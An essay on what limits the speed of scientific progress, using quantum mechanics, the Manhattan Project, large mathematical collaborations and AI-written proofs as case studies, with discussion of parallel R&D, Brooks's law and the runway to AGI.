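Louis de Broglie applied Einstein's idea to matter in 1923 and assigned every particle a wavelength h/p, where p is its momentum. If a whole number n of these wavelengths must fit around a circular orbit of radius r, then 2πr = nh/p, and so pr = nh/2π. This is Bohr's rule for the allowed orbits, which physicists had to assume until then.

Werner Heisenberg started from Bohr's correspondence principle, by which quantum results must merge into classical ones at low frequencies. Nobody had observed an electron's orbit, so in July 1925 he replaced the orbit with a table of the frequencies and strengths of the light that the atom emits in each possible jump. The product of two such tables depended on the order of multiplication, which he regarded as a difficulty. Max Born recognised the tables as matrices, and in September he and Pascual Jordan derived the basic rule of matrix mechanics,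 pq − qp = h/2πi, for momentum p and position q.

Erwin Schrödinger took up de Broglie's waves after Einstein praised them in a paper on gases. In January 1926 he submitted a paper giving an equation whose solutions are standing waves. The equation determines the atom's energy levels much as a string's length determines its notes. In June Born proposed that the wave gives the probability of finding a particle at a given place. In December Paul Dirac and Jordan each put the whole theory into one general form, which Heisenberg used in March 1927 to show that a particle's position and momentum cannot both have exact values.

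### Measurements and ideas

The table gives the last result that each step depended on and the time between the two. The choice of last result is sometimes debatable.

| Step | Date | Last result needed | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planck's energy units | 1900 | Long-wavelength measurements, 1900 | Months |
| Einstein's light quanta | 1905 | Wien's formula, 1896 | 9 years |
| Bohr's atom | 1913 | Rutherford's nucleus, 1911 | 2 years |
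| Sommerfeld's orbits | 1916 | Bohr's atom, 1913 | 3 years |
| De Broglie's matter waves | 1923 | Bohr's atom, 1913 | 10 years |
| Heisenberg's mechanics | July 1925 | Kramers's theory of how atoms scatter light, 1924 | 1 year |
| Schrödinger's equation | January 1926 | De Broglie's waves, 1923 | 2 years |
| Born's probabilities | June 1926 | Schrödinger's equation | 5 months |
| Dirac and Jordan's general theory | December 1926 | Born's probabilities | 5 months |
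| Heisenberg's uncertainty relations | March 1927 | The general theory | 4 months |

Only Planck's and Bohr's steps had to wait for an experiment. Arthur Compton discovered in 1922 that X-rays bounce off electrons as particles would, but this mainly persuaded physicists to accept light quanta, to which Einstein had already assigned energy in 1905 and momentum in 1916. Few physicists believed in them before Compton's result. When Planck and three colleagues proposed Einstein for the Prussian Academy in 1913, they asked its members not to hold light quanta too much against him. *Einstein Defiant* (Bolles, 2004) describes Bohr as still refusing to accept them after Compton's result. He accepted them in mid-1925, after a further experiment by Walther Bothe and Hans Geiger.

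Physicists developed the theory without waiting for direct evidence that electrons behave as waves. Clinton Davisson and Lester Germer published that evidence, electron diffraction, in 1927, more than a year after Schrödinger published his equation.

Even if theorists had taken each step as soon as they had the results it depended on, they could hardly have got the hydrogen atom right before Rutherford proposed the nucleus in 1911. Six steps lead from the nucleus to the uncertainty relations by way of de Broglie and Schrödinger, and the last three took about four and a half months each. At that pace, all six would have taken a little over two years, and physicists would have had the complete theory in 1913 instead of 1927.

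That leaves at most about fourteen years that better thinkers, or more of them, might have saved. The First World War took up four of those years. The last steps were probably also easier than the earlier ones, because by 1926 everyone had an equation to work on and could tell whether an answer was right.

### What the second route saved

Physicists had two working theories by early 1926. Matrix mechanics came from Bohr's ideas about atoms, and wave mechanics came from Einstein's ideas about light. Schrödinger knew of Heisenberg's theory, but its algebra put him off. The two theories gave the same answers wherever anyone compared them, including the same energy levels for a vibrating particle.

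Wave mechanics made calculation much easier. Wolfgang Pauli had derived the energy levels of hydrogen with matrices in January 1926, and *The Hydrogen Atom* (2015) stresses how much work it took him. Schrödinger submitted a far simpler derivation ten days later. *Historical Background as an Essential Ingredient for the Understanding of New Developments* quotes a letter from June in which Heisenberg told Pauli that the greatest result of Schrödinger's theory was the calculation of matrix elements, the entries in Heisenberg's own tables.

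*The Dual Dynamical Foundation of Orthodox Quantum Mechanics* (2024) points out that Schrödinger also borrowed from matrix mechanics, taking from it his rule for the brightness of spectral lines. He could do so because in March 1926 he had shown how to translate between matrix mechanics and his own wave mechanics. Pauli worked out the connection in a letter of 12 April, and Carl Eckart, in California, did so independently in June.

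None of these proofs was complete. *Chasing Individuation* (2016) finds that Schrödinger never rigorously proved the translation from waves back to matrices, and Physics Today credits John von Neumann with settling the matter in the late 1920s and early 1930s. Physicists had continued their work without waiting for a rigorous proof, so it was not on the critical path, though a rough proof was useful within weeks.

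If Heisenberg had never written his paper, Schrödinger's equation would probably still have appeared six months later, since it did not draw on matrix mechanics. Without Schrödinger, the delay might not have been much longer. In December 1925 Cornelius Lanczos had already tried to rewrite matrix mechanics with continuous functions. El'yashevich explains that Lanczos did not find the explicit form of the central function in his equation, but that Schrödinger's equation leads to a function of exactly the kind Lanczos described. Meanwhile, Born and Norbert Wiener were replacing matrices with operators, the mathematical tools that Schrödinger used to translate between matrix and wave mechanics. *The Rise of Quantum Mechanics* (2008) traces this work to Born's stay at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that winter. Having both routes therefore probably saved months, perhaps a year, and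 a lot of laborious algebra.

### From six authors to eighty

Quantum theory grew up in a handful of institutions, as Joas (2025), in *The Role of Applications in the History of Quantum Mechanics*, describes, and young physicists moved between them. After Heisenberg's paper their number grew quickly. A count of the original papers in El'yashevich's bibliography, by date of submission, gives these figures:

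| Period | New papers | Different authors so far |
|---|---|---|
| July–December 1925 | 7 | 6 |
| January–June 1926 | 33 | 21 |
| July–December 1926 | 65 | 53 |
| January–June 1927 | 49 | 66 |
| July–December 1927 | 40 | 81 |

The total is 194, which agrees with the figure of almost 200 in Physics Today. El'yashevich calls his list incomplete, so the count may fall in 1927 only because he left out more of the routine work. According to the abstract of a talk at the University of British Columbia's chemistry department, more than 200 publications appeared within 18 months of Heisenberg's paper, and most of their authors were under 30 and had no permanent post. El'yashevich's list has about 110 publications for the same period. The historian Kojevnikov, in *Knabenphysik* ("boys' physics"), puts the young community at about 200 postdoctoral and graduate students.

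Most of these people were not working on the chain. About 15 of the 194 papers contain the main steps from Heisenberg's tables to the uncertainty relations, and six people wrote them: Heisenberg, Born, Jordan, Dirac, Pauli and Schrödinger. Which papers to count is again a matter of judgement, but a more generous selection would still exclude the great majority.

The others applied the theory. Lucy Mensing used it on two-atom molecules, Walter Heitler and Fritz London explained in 1927 how two hydrogen atoms bond, and further papers dealt with helium, collisions, X-ray scattering and electrons in metals. Someone working on helium needed Schrödinger's equation but seldom needed to wait for the person working on collisions. The field's surface area had grown, meaning that its problems divided more readily into defined parts that people could work on at once. After 1926 a newcomer could solve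 the equation for a chosen atom without having to help find it first, as would have been necessary before 1925.

The extra people made the theory mature sooner. To mature, a paradigm has to beat its rivals on the problems it was meant for, and Heisenberg accounted for the spectrum of helium in July 1926, a year after his first paper. Any effect on the chain of successive steps is harder to see. Born and Jordan took only two months to follow Heisenberg in 1925, but each step from Born's probabilities onwards took four or five months, with many more physicists in the field.

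### Near-simultaneous discoveries

Several results of these years had more than one discoverer. Dirac worked out the algebra behind Heisenberg's tables 41 days after Born and Jordan. The second derivation of the hydrogen levels came 10 days after the first, and the second demonstration that the two theories were equivalent came 25 days after the first. Gregor Wentzel and Léon Brillouin found the same approximation method 17 days apart, and Dirac and Jordan completed their general theories 16 days apart.

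The oddest case is a version of the wave equation that respects Einstein's relativity. Pauli wrote it in a letter in April 1926 but did not publish it. Oskar Klein submitted it for publication 16 days later, and six more papers or pairs of papers followed before the end of September. The equation does not describe the electron correctly, because it leaves out the electron's spin. In 1928 Dirac found an equation that does.

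A gap of a few weeks suggests that a hundred times as many physicists would have reached these results at most a few weeks sooner. Dirac and Jordan finished almost together, about five months after Born's paper. If the search for each result had been memoryless, with many equally able people looking, the second discovery should have followed the first after roughly as long as the first had taken. One explanation for the shorter gap is that the step had a minimum time, because anyone taking it had to absorb the same papers and do similar calculations.

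The short gaps are also partly a product of fast publication. Journals usually printed papers within two months, so a physicist who was three months behind would have read the answer and stopped, and the unfinished work would not appear in the record. Both effects probably contributed, and the dates alone are not enough to separate them.

Printing also took time. Schrödinger's equation had to reach Born, Born's interpretation had to reach Dirac, and Dirac's general theory had to reach Heisenberg. If printing took two months for each paper, it could account for up to six of the fourteen months between Schrödinger's equation and the uncertainty relations. The true figure is lower, since one journal printed Born's first note in two weeks and physicists also exchanged letters and visits. Instant sharing of results would have shortened these delays, but adding researchers would not have.

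### A hundred Einsteins

Trammell remarked that a hundred Einsteins might have been slower than an Einstein and a Bohr, because copies, however clever, tend to overlook the same things. Some good historical evidence supports this. Bohr rejected light quanta for twenty years, so a hundred Bohrs might have been very slow to reach matter waves. Einstein wrote in 1949 that it still seemed a wonder to him that Bohr had found the laws of the atom on such a contradictory basis. He had also thought it a weakness of his own 1916 theory of light that it left the timing of emission to chance, so a hundred Einsteins might have resisted Born's probabilities, although Born took the idea partly from Einstein.

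Physicists also kept working on both theories because their tastes differed. Bolles writes that in the spring of 1926 the data supported both, and that physicists chose between them by instinct. Einstein congratulated Schrödinger on a decisive advance and thought that others were on the wrong track. If everyone had shared his instinct, physicists might have abandoned the matrix theory.

Suppose a paradigm needs five steps, and any one way of thinking has a 50% chance (an invented figure) of being able to find each one. Identical copies then have a 1 in 32 chance, or about 3%, of completing all five, however many copies there are. With two independent ways of thinking the probability is 24%, and with ten it is 99.5%. No parallel exponent λ can represent this limit on identical copies, because any λ above zero implies that enough copies will eventually complete all five steps.

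But blind spots need not be permanent. Bohr changed his mind when experiments made his old view hard to defend. Einstein worked on atoms in solids as well as on light, so a hundred copies of him, each starting from a different problem, might have developed different views.

Some of the useful differences between the physicists were in knowledge. Physics Today notes that nearly all physicists of the time, including Heisenberg, were unfamiliar with matrices. Born knew about them, whereas a hundred copies of Heisenberg would have been stuck until one of them read the right textbook. Copies of an AI system that has read all the textbooks would not need a Born to tell them about matrices. They might still need someone who disliked their favourite theory, as Schrödinger disliked Heisenberg's. Trammell's argument depends on such differences in taste, and the evidence for them is thinner because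 it comes mostly from the opinions of a few famous men.

Variety also did not prevent duplication. The Max Planck Institute for the History of Science's *The Networks of Early Quantum Theory* describes a communal effort that no scientist could have managed alone. Yet physicists in Copenhagen, Leningrad, Zurich, Brussels and Paris all derived the same relativistic equation within a few months. They had different teachers and languages, but they had read the same papers and saw the same obvious next problem.

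We also can't tell from a single history whether Bohr mattered because he thought differently from Einstein or because he was one more very able physicist. The number of physicists may have been a real limit. Day (2021), in *Postdocs then and now*, recalls that money for physics was scarce in Europe after the war and that even Heisenberg and Pauli struggled to find permanent jobs. With ten times as many posts in 1913, somebody might have combined Einstein's quanta with Bohr's orbits well before de Broglie. Or the additional physicists might have spent the decade calculating ever more elaborate orbits, which was respected work at the time. Sommerfeld's textbook on the subject went through four editions between 1919 and 1924. The surge of physicists in 1926 doesn't settle the question either, because they arrived after the equation had been found and mostly worked on other problems.

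## The Manhattan Project: running alternatives at the same time

The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, had one goal and nearly all the money it asked for, whereas the founders of quantum mechanics had few posts and little money. People therefore often cite the project as proof that a government can speed up research by spending more. Although the project didn't create a new paradigm, it did turn new physics into a working bomb, and its history shows fairly clearly what sped the work up and what the work had to wait for.

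### From fission to the first test

Fission is the splitting of a heavy atomic nucleus, which releases energy and a few neutrons. Those neutrons can split further nuclei in a chain reaction. Gosling (2010), in *The Manhattan Project*, the US Department of Energy's official history, gives these dates:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 1938 | Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discover fission in Berlin |
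| February 1940 | First US government money for the work: $6,000 |
| February 1941 | Glenn Seaborg identifies plutonium |
| July 1941 | A British committee reports that a uranium bomb is feasible |
| December 1942 | First chain reaction, in Chicago; President Roosevelt approves full-scale plants |
| Spring 1943 | The bomb laboratory opens at Los Alamos, New Mexico |
| 17 July 1944 | The project gives up its plutonium gun |
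| 16 July 1945 | First test of a bomb |

By the end of the war the project had spent about $2.2 billion. Most of its workers built and ran factories. Oak Ridge in Tennessee, which enriched uranium, had 75,000 residents at its peak, and Hanford in Washington State, which made plutonium, had 50,000 by the summer of 1944.

The whole effort took six years and seven months, and large-scale funding began only about halfway through. Researchers needed some of the first half to get results that the later work depended on, such as which kind of uranium splits easily and how much of it a bomb would take. Much of the rest of that half was lost because governments were slow to act, and a more determined government could probably have saved a year or more.

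### Several methods at once

A bomb could use either uranium-235 or plutonium. Uranium-235 makes up 0.7% of natural uranium and is chemically identical to the rest. Plutonium forms when ordinary uranium absorbs neutrons in a reactor, and chemists can extract it from the uranium because it is a different element.

In May 1942 the scientists in charge had four ways of producing these materials. Gaseous diffusion forces uranium gas through porous barriers, centrifuges spin it, and electromagnetic separation bends beams of charged uranium atoms with magnets. The fourth was the reactor. The scientists could not tell which would work best, so they recommended pursuing all four. In November the project dropped the centrifuge, because vibration kept breaking parts of the trial machine, and went straight to building full-scale plants for the other three.

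Relying on a single method would have been dangerous, because expert opinion kept changing. The British report had backed gaseous diffusion alone. In the autumn of 1942 the American committee considered pursuing only the electromagnetic method, and weeks later a review panel ranked gaseous diffusion first again. In the summer of 1944 gaseous diffusion still lacked an adequate barrier, and the electromagnetic plant was producing far less than its planners had expected.

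The solution was to run the rival methods in sequence. Other plants enriched the uranium slightly, and the electromagnetic plant completed the enrichment. One of these other plants used thermal diffusion, which the government's Uranium Committee had judged not worth pursuing in 1940. The method was available to the project only because Philip Abelson had continued to work on it for the Navy, outside the project. In April 1944 Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, drew attention to Abelson's results.

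The project also saved time by starting steps before it had the results they depended on. Its leaders decided to build Hanford before anyone had checked that plutonium releases enough neutrons for a bomb. According to *Technical Review to August 1944*, a chapter of the laboratory's history, Los Alamos made that measurement in July 1943 on an almost invisible speck of plutonium, and the result was favourable. But when steps overlap like this, a wrong guess means redoing work. The project built the electromagnetic plant without first building a pilot plant, and in December 1943 General Leslie Groves, the head of the project, had to shut down the plant's first unit because the magnet coils were shorting out. The first four units began running together four months late.

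### Nelson's analysis of parallel efforts

The economist Richard Nelson worked out when this kind of duplication is worthwhile, first in a study for RAND, a research institute that advised the US Air Force, and then in a 1961 journal article. *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (Nelson, 1959) favours parallel work when developers want a large technical advance, do not know which approach is best, and can build prototypes cheaply compared with the whole system. RAND's summary adds the condition that early work should substantially reduce the uncertainty, since otherwise developers would not know which approaches to drop.

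Suppose a laboratory needs a device and can choose among many approaches. The first six months of work on any approach cost $5 million and reveal whether the rest will take 12 months or 36, which are equally likely. Each further month costs another $5 million.

| Strategy | Expected months | Expected cost ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Choose one approach and stay with it | 30 | 125 |
| Study one at a time until a fast one turns up | 24 | 70 |
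| Study two at once and keep the better | 24 | 100 |
| Study four at once and keep the best | 19.5 | 87.5 |
| Study four at once, and four more whenever all are slow | 18.4 | 81.3 |
| Study eight at once and keep the best | 18.1 | 100.5 |

With four approaches, the chance that all are slow is 1 in 16, so the remaining development takes 13.5 months on average instead of 24. The three extra studies cost $15 million and save $52.5 million. Parallel work is therefore faster and cheaper than committing to one approach at the start. Trying approaches one after another costs least but takes four and a half months longer than studying four at once.

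Returns diminish quickly. Going from four approaches to eight saves less than a month and a half, and no number can bring the total below 18 months. If each early study cost $50 million, running four at once instead of one would raise the total cost from $170 million to $267.5 million. The approaches must also have different weaknesses, because if all four relied on the same slow component, studying four would be no better than studying one.

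Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, found that backing more approaches is worthwhile when the benefits are larger and when each approach is less likely to succeed. He also found some advantage in combining parallel and successive attempts, as the fifth row does.

The Manhattan Project went well beyond cheap prototypes and built full-scale plants for three methods before anyone knew whether any of them would work. That makes sense only if delay would do great harm. Groves thought it would, and told the Chicago scientists that time was more important than money.

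### The measurement that had to wait

Los Alamos also pursued two bomb designs. A gun bomb fires one piece of uranium or plutonium into another, and together the pieces are big enough for an explosive chain reaction. An implosion bomb uses ordinary explosives to squeeze a single piece from all sides until it is dense enough for the same reaction. Guns were familiar, so the laboratory organised its early work around the gun design and kept implosion as a backup.

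A gun brings the pieces together slowly by nuclear standards. If a stray neutron starts the reaction while the pieces are still approaching each other, they melt before they meet. Chemists can remove the impurities that produce some of these neutrons, but others come from spontaneous fission, in which a nucleus splits without being hit, and purification cannot prevent that.

Early measurements on plutonium made in cyclotrons, which are particle accelerators, suggested that spontaneous fission would not be a serious problem. But cyclotrons made very little plutonium. *The Origins of Blast Loaded Vessels* (Morgan, 2021) mentions a yield of 28 millionths of a gram. Reactor plutonium also has a different composition, because some of the plutonium-239 absorbs another neutron and becomes plutonium-240, which splits spontaneously much more often. The share of plutonium-240 grows with exposure to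 neutrons. Nobody could measure the spontaneous fission rate of reactor plutonium until a reactor had made some.

A trial reactor at Oak Ridge started up in 1943. According to the Nuclear Museum, Emilio Segrè of Los Alamos received the first sample of its plutonium on 5 April 1944. *Nuclear Science for the Manhattan Project and Comparison to Today's ENDF Data* (2021) recounts that his group found a spontaneous fission rate five times higher than expected. Removing the plutonium-240 that caused it would have required another enormous separation plant. In July the project gave up the plutonium gun, and implosion became the only way to use Hanford's plutonium.

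The result was not a complete surprise. Seaborg had warned that long exposure would produce plutonium-240, and measurements at Los Alamos had given theorists a separate reason to expect it. Bernstein (2007) points out that physicists had also expected high rates of spontaneous fission but were surprised by how much plutonium-240 the reactor made. A larger group of theorists might have raised the alarm sooner, but the laboratory would probably not have cancelled its main design because of a forecast alone.

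The news could easily have come later. After the project moved the main plutonium plant to Hanford, Arthur Compton, who ran the Chicago laboratory, saw no need for a reactor at Oak Ridge. DuPont, the chemical company that built both, wanted one for practice. Hanford's first plutonium reached Los Alamos only in February 1945, ten months after Oak Ridge's. (*The Taming of Plutonium* (2021) attributes the July 1944 decision to plutonium from Hanford, but these dates rule that out.)

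### What more staff could have changed

More physicists at Los Alamos could not have made the measurement happen sooner, because it depended on a reactor whose design depended on the pile experiments in Chicago. After the reactor started, its fuel needed time to accumulate plutonium, then several weeks to lose some of its radioactivity, and then chemical processing. More builders might have saved a month or two. More uranium and graphite in 1942 would also have helped, because shortages of both delayed the Chicago pile.

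Extra people could have made more difference to implosion. Seth Neddermeyer ran the early tests with little support until late 1943, when the mathematician John von Neumann showed that a faster implosion would need less plutonium, and that the plutonium could be less pure. *Technical Review to August 1944* notes that even then the work gained priority only slowly, as new staff arrived. If the laboratory had staffed both designs equally from the start, implosion might have been six months further along when the gun failed, though this is a guess. Part of the delay was due to a missing idea, which more staff might or might not have supplied.

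Even six more months of progress on implosion would hardly have changed the date of the test, because the schedule depended on plutonium production at Hanford. Plutonium began to arrive in quantity only in May 1945, and the test took place on 16 July, so a perfectly prepared Los Alamos could have saved about eleven weeks at most.

Extra workers might have saved more time at Hanford. A labour shortage in 1943 stopped construction of the plutonium extraction plants, although they were still ready at about the same time as the first fuel. The first reactor also shut down within two days of starting in September 1944, because xenon, a fission product, was absorbing its neutrons. DuPont had installed spare fuel tubes over the objections of some scientists, and filling them solved the problem. Without those tubes, no number of extra physicists could have fixed the reactor quickly.

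After July 1944 the extra staff at Los Alamos kept implosion from becoming the slowest step. Oppenheimer reorganised the laboratory that month, according to the Department of Energy, with one division for the bomb and its implosion experiments and another for the explosives. The laboratory had already done about nine months of serious work on implosion as a standby. If it had started only in July, a larger staff could have made up only part of that time. The project also had a backup in the uranium gun, which did not depend on plutonium, and still expected to have one ready by 1 August 1945.

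### Brooks's law

The reinforcements of 1944 seem to contradict Brooks's law, which holds that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of a large operating system at IBM, stated the law in his 1975 book *The Mythical Man-Month*. Newcomers take up the time of the people who train them, and everyone has more colleagues to coordinate with. Doubling a team from ten people to twenty raises the number of pairs who may need to coordinate from 45 to 190. Some tasks also cannot be divided among several people.

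Suppose ten engineers have two months of work left and ten more join them. For the first two months, the newcomers produce nothing and take up half of the original engineers' time. The original ten complete half of the remaining work, and all twenty need another two weeks for the rest, so the project finishes two weeks late. With twelve months of work left, the same ten newcomers would cut the time to seven and a half months. The break-even point is three months of remaining work, and extra meetings would raise it.

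According to Gosling, when Los Alamos had about a year left, James Conant, one of the project's scientific leaders, sent it every scientist that Chicago and Oak Ridge could spare, hired all the civilian machinists he could find and arranged for Army enlisted men to help. Gosling credits these and other changes with keeping the laboratory on track. Many of the newcomers already knew the physics or had a trade, and the people casting explosives did not need to consult daily with the people purifying plutonium.

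The law therefore applies best to closely connected work that is nearly finished, when newcomers have a lot to learn. AI copies would need little training, so they would avoid the main source of delay in the example, but they would still need some coordination.

### Surface area and the runway

By 1942, building the bomb had become a list of engineering problems that the project could give to different groups. In *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, Levin and Maas (2020) say that a problem that can be divided this way has a large "surface area". They use "runway" for the period in which a huge budget could finish the job within a few years.

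As a counterexample, they argue that if the United States had spent 0.4%, 4% or even 40% of its national income on military uses of nuclear physics in 1932, it would probably still not have had a bomb by 1935. Nobody knew of fission then, so nobody could have listed enrichment or metallurgy as problems to solve.

A vast budget in 1932 could have brought the atomic bomb forward by several years, but not to 1935. James Chadwick discovered the neutron in 1932, and Enrico Fermi first bombarded uranium with neutrons in 1934, producing fission without recognising it. Even if he had recognised it and a government had approved full-scale plants the same day, the project would have taken until late 1936 at the earliest, because two and a half years passed between Roosevelt's approval and the test. That date also allows no time for the research done from 1939 to 1942. The four years between Fermi's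 experiment and Hahn's discovery of fission look easier to shorten. Some scientists noticed at the time that Fermi's products behaved like lighter elements, and a larger, more varied field might have followed that up.

Levin and Maas apply the idea to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that at least matches people in every cognitive domain. They set out three scenarios:

- The field is approaching a runway but needs more basic research first. They considered this the most likely.
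- The field is already on the runway, because larger versions of existing methods will be enough.
- There will be no runway, because one cheap theoretical breakthrough will suddenly complete the job.

They also list signs that the surface area is growing, including defined sub-problems, several possible ways around each bottleneck, and quick feedback from experiments. They note that long training in the physical world would limit the speed of any project.

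Their evidence against the second scenario was largely financial. In 2020 no AI laboratory had secured even a few billion dollars a year, although five technology companies had research budgets above $10 billion. They scaled the peak budgets of the Manhattan Project and the Apollo Moon programme to the size of the US economy and got about $80 billion a year, which they thought private funders effectively could not afford.

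That evidence no longer holds. Tom's Hardware (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, reports that the four companies plan capital spending of about nine times that sum. Not all of it is for AI, and much of the AI share will serve customers instead of research. The companies also compete with one another, so they will duplicate work that a single project would have shared.

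By Levin and Maas's reasoning, spending on this scale suggests that people with inside knowledge now see ways to turn money into progress. Those people may be wrong, as in an example Levin and Maas mention, the Strategic Computing Initiative. The US military research agency DARPA spent about $100 million a year on it from 1983 to 1993 in the mistaken belief that the field was ready. The companies could also be right about the profits from today's methods while AGI still depends on an idea that nobody has had. In that case, the field would still be in the first scenario.

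## Mathematics divided among many workers

Pure mathematicians seldom have to wait for an experiment, so delays in a large mathematical project mostly come from finding the ideas, checking them and fitting the pieces together. Two big collaborations and a recent mass release of AI-written proofs give some idea of how long each task takes and how much extra workers can shorten it.

### Twenty-two million questions

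In September 2024 the mathematician Terence Tao invited anyone interested to join the Equational Theories Project. The project studied sets with a single operation, written ◇, which combines any two elements into one. A law is an equation that holds for all elements, such as x ◇ y = y ◇ x. There are 4,694 different laws that use the operation at most four times, and Tao wanted to know which laws imply which others. That makes 4,694 × 4,693 = 22,028,942 questions.

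*Equational Theories Project*, by two participants, Weber and Tsyrklevich (2025), gives a simple example. Law 4 is x = x ◇ y, and law 3 is x = x ◇ x. Law 4 implies law 3, because y can be any element, including x. Law 3 does not imply law 4, and one counterexample proves this. If the only elements are 0 and 1, and x ◇ y is the larger of x and y, then 0 ◇ 0 = 0 and 1 ◇ 1 = 1, so law 3 holds, but 0 ◇ 1 = 1, so law 4 fails.

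Most answers followed from other answers. If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C without a separate proof. *The Equational Theories Project* (Bolan, Breitner and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 8.2 million of the implications are true but that only 10,657 needed a direct proof. One counterexample could settle even more questions, since a single operation can satisfy many laws and break many others. A computer search covered all 4.3 billion operations on sets of two to four elements, and 524 of them refuted 13.6 million implications, or 98% of the false ones. (The paper gives 96.3%, which matches its count for sets of up to three elements.) The search took 165 processor-hours, so one processor could have settled three-fifths of the project's questions in a week.

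More than fifty people shared the rest. They claimed tasks on a public list, and software let only one person hold each task, which kept duplication low. Some ran automated theorem provers, programs that search for proofs by themselves, while others designed counterexamples. Contributors could work on a few implications with a single technique and ignore everything else, so the problem offered many separate places to start.

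All contributors had to submit their results in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Earlier online collaborations, the Polymath projects, had relied on human moderators to review and combine contributions, but moderating by hand would have been infeasible for 22 million statements.

### The last 362

The number of open questions fell very quickly at first. These dates come from Weber and Tsyrklevich's slides and the project's paper:

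| Days since launch | Date | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 September 2024 | 22,028,942 questions open |
| 9 | 4 October 2024 | Lean proofs of all the true implications |
| 21 | 16 October 2024 | 362 questions open |
| 57 | 21 November 2024 | All questions answered, some only informally |
| 111 | 14 January 2025 | Three answers still to be written in Lean |
| 201 | 14 April 2025 | All answers checked in Lean |

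Perhaps two dozen of the false implications needed their own delicate constructions. Many of the harder cases were settled with what the participants called a greedy construction. To show that law A does not imply law B, they started with a few entries of a multiplication table that break B, then filled in one blank at a time, using a new element each time. Whenever A forced a further entry, they filled that in too. The table grows without end, so the method needs extra rules to guarantee that two forced entries never clash. Provers were good at testing a proposed rule, but the participants could not fully automate guessing good ones.

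Law 1729, x = (y ◇ y) ◇ ((y ◇ x) ◇ y), was the last law participants resolved. To show that it does not imply law 817, they chose an operation for the squares (elements of the form y ◇ y) and extended it to the other elements in stages. Finding this proof and writing it in Lean took several months. Several people wrote the Lean version, which has just over 4,000 lines.

A few people did much of the thinking at this stage. One list of outstanding laws in the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* credits Pace Nielsen with analyzing at least four of them and Tao with analyzing another. A related but harder question, whether law 677 implies law 255 on finite sets, was still open in December 2025 despite extensive efforts. Automated provers produced some proofs, but these were false because participants had entered the question incorrectly.

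### Fitting Amdahl's law

The participants settled 99.998% of the questions in the first 21 days, about a tenth of the project's duration. This percentage can't be used in Amdahl's law as the part that divides among workers, because the law requires a share of working time and the easy questions took hardly any. Using it would wrongly give a maximum speed-up of about 60,000.

The result is very different when measured in calendar time. Finding the last 362 answers took 36 days, or 18% of the total, and writing the remaining proofs in Lean took another 144 days, or 72%. If unlimited help had eliminated the first 21 days and left the other 180 unchanged, the project would have finished only 1.12 times as fast.

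That figure is too pessimistic, because most of those 180 days were not serial. More volunteers could have written different proofs in Lean at the same time, and several people did share the longest one. Participants also worked on the finite version of the problem and other side projects. If a fully staffed group had needed 40 days for law 1729 (a guess), and everything else could have been done in parallel, the maximum speedup would have been about fivefold.

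Even the 36 days of searching are weak evidence of serial depth. Suppose 24 hard questions are open, each has its own team, and each search is memoryless and takes ten days on average. The last answer then arrives after about 38 days on average, even though no question depends on another, because the project has to wait for the unluckiest team. If teams that finished could join the remaining searches and speed them up in proportion to the number of teams working, the last answer would arrive after ten days on average.

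Some of the work did depend on earlier results, though. Bolan and colleagues describe how work on the easier questions produced techniques that became increasingly necessary for the hardest ones, and the proof for law 1729 combined many of the earlier constructions. Perhaps three or four ideas in the project each depended on the one before. A thousand extra people in the first week would have finished the easy questions sooner, but some of them would then have had to invent those ideas in order.

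### The classification of finite simple groups

The classification of the finite simple groups was a much older collaboration, with no computer to check how its parts fitted together. A group is a collection of operations that can be combined and undone, such as the rotations of a cube. The finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, roughly as the primes are for whole numbers. The classification theorem lists them as three kinds of infinite families and 26 exceptions. About a hundred authors wrote the proof, which fills tens of thousands of pages in several hundred articles.

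At first, mathematicians could not divide this work. In the 1950s Richard Brauer proposed studying a simple group through its involutions, operations that cancel out when performed twice. The method could be general only if every simple group, apart from the simplest kind, contains an involution. Walter Feit and John Thompson proved in the early 1960s that they all do. In 1972 Daniel Gorenstein set out a sixteen-step programme for completing the classification. Ronald Solomon, who had finished his doctorate the year before, heard Gorenstein lecture and joined the effort.

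The structure of the proof made it easier to divide among many people. The proof considers the smallest simple group missing from the list, if there is one. Any simple group that appears inside this one is smaller and must therefore be on the list. Everyone could thus assume the smaller groups were known, even while colleagues were still working on other cases. Gorenstein and Koichiro Harada also proved a theorem that settled the case of one class of groups and split the rest into two main types, which different people could study separately.

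Under this arrangement, one unfinished case left the whole theorem unproved, because every case relied on the assumption that the smallest group missing from the list had no other missing groups inside it. Gorenstein announced in the early 1980s that the classification was complete, believing that Geoffrey Mason had dealt with the quasithin groups. But Mason's long manuscript was incomplete, and he never published it. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed the gap in 2004 with two books of about 1,300 pages. In 2008, Harada and Solomon filled a smaller gap, a case that everyone had overlooked.

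The shared work took about ten years after Gorenstein's plan, and completing the proof took another twenty. Most of that second period looks avoidable. Aschbacher and Smith needed years to write their proof, but somebody could have started in 1983. Few people had the expertise, and repairing a theorem that most mathematicians already considered proved brought little recognition. A public list of unproved cases, like the one Tao's volunteers used, would have made the quasithin gap easy to notice.

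### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, produced largely by a model it had not released. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems and grouped the results it chose to publish into 372 families. An average result took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. At that rate, one instance would have needed less than seven weeks to produce 372 results, not counting the failures. Enough copies running in parallel could in principle have produced them in an afternoon.

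The claims include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem in theoretical computer science, and a partial result towards the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians have not confirmed either. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), about 42% of the main results come with a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable, but expects errors, possibly serious, among those without a Lean proof.

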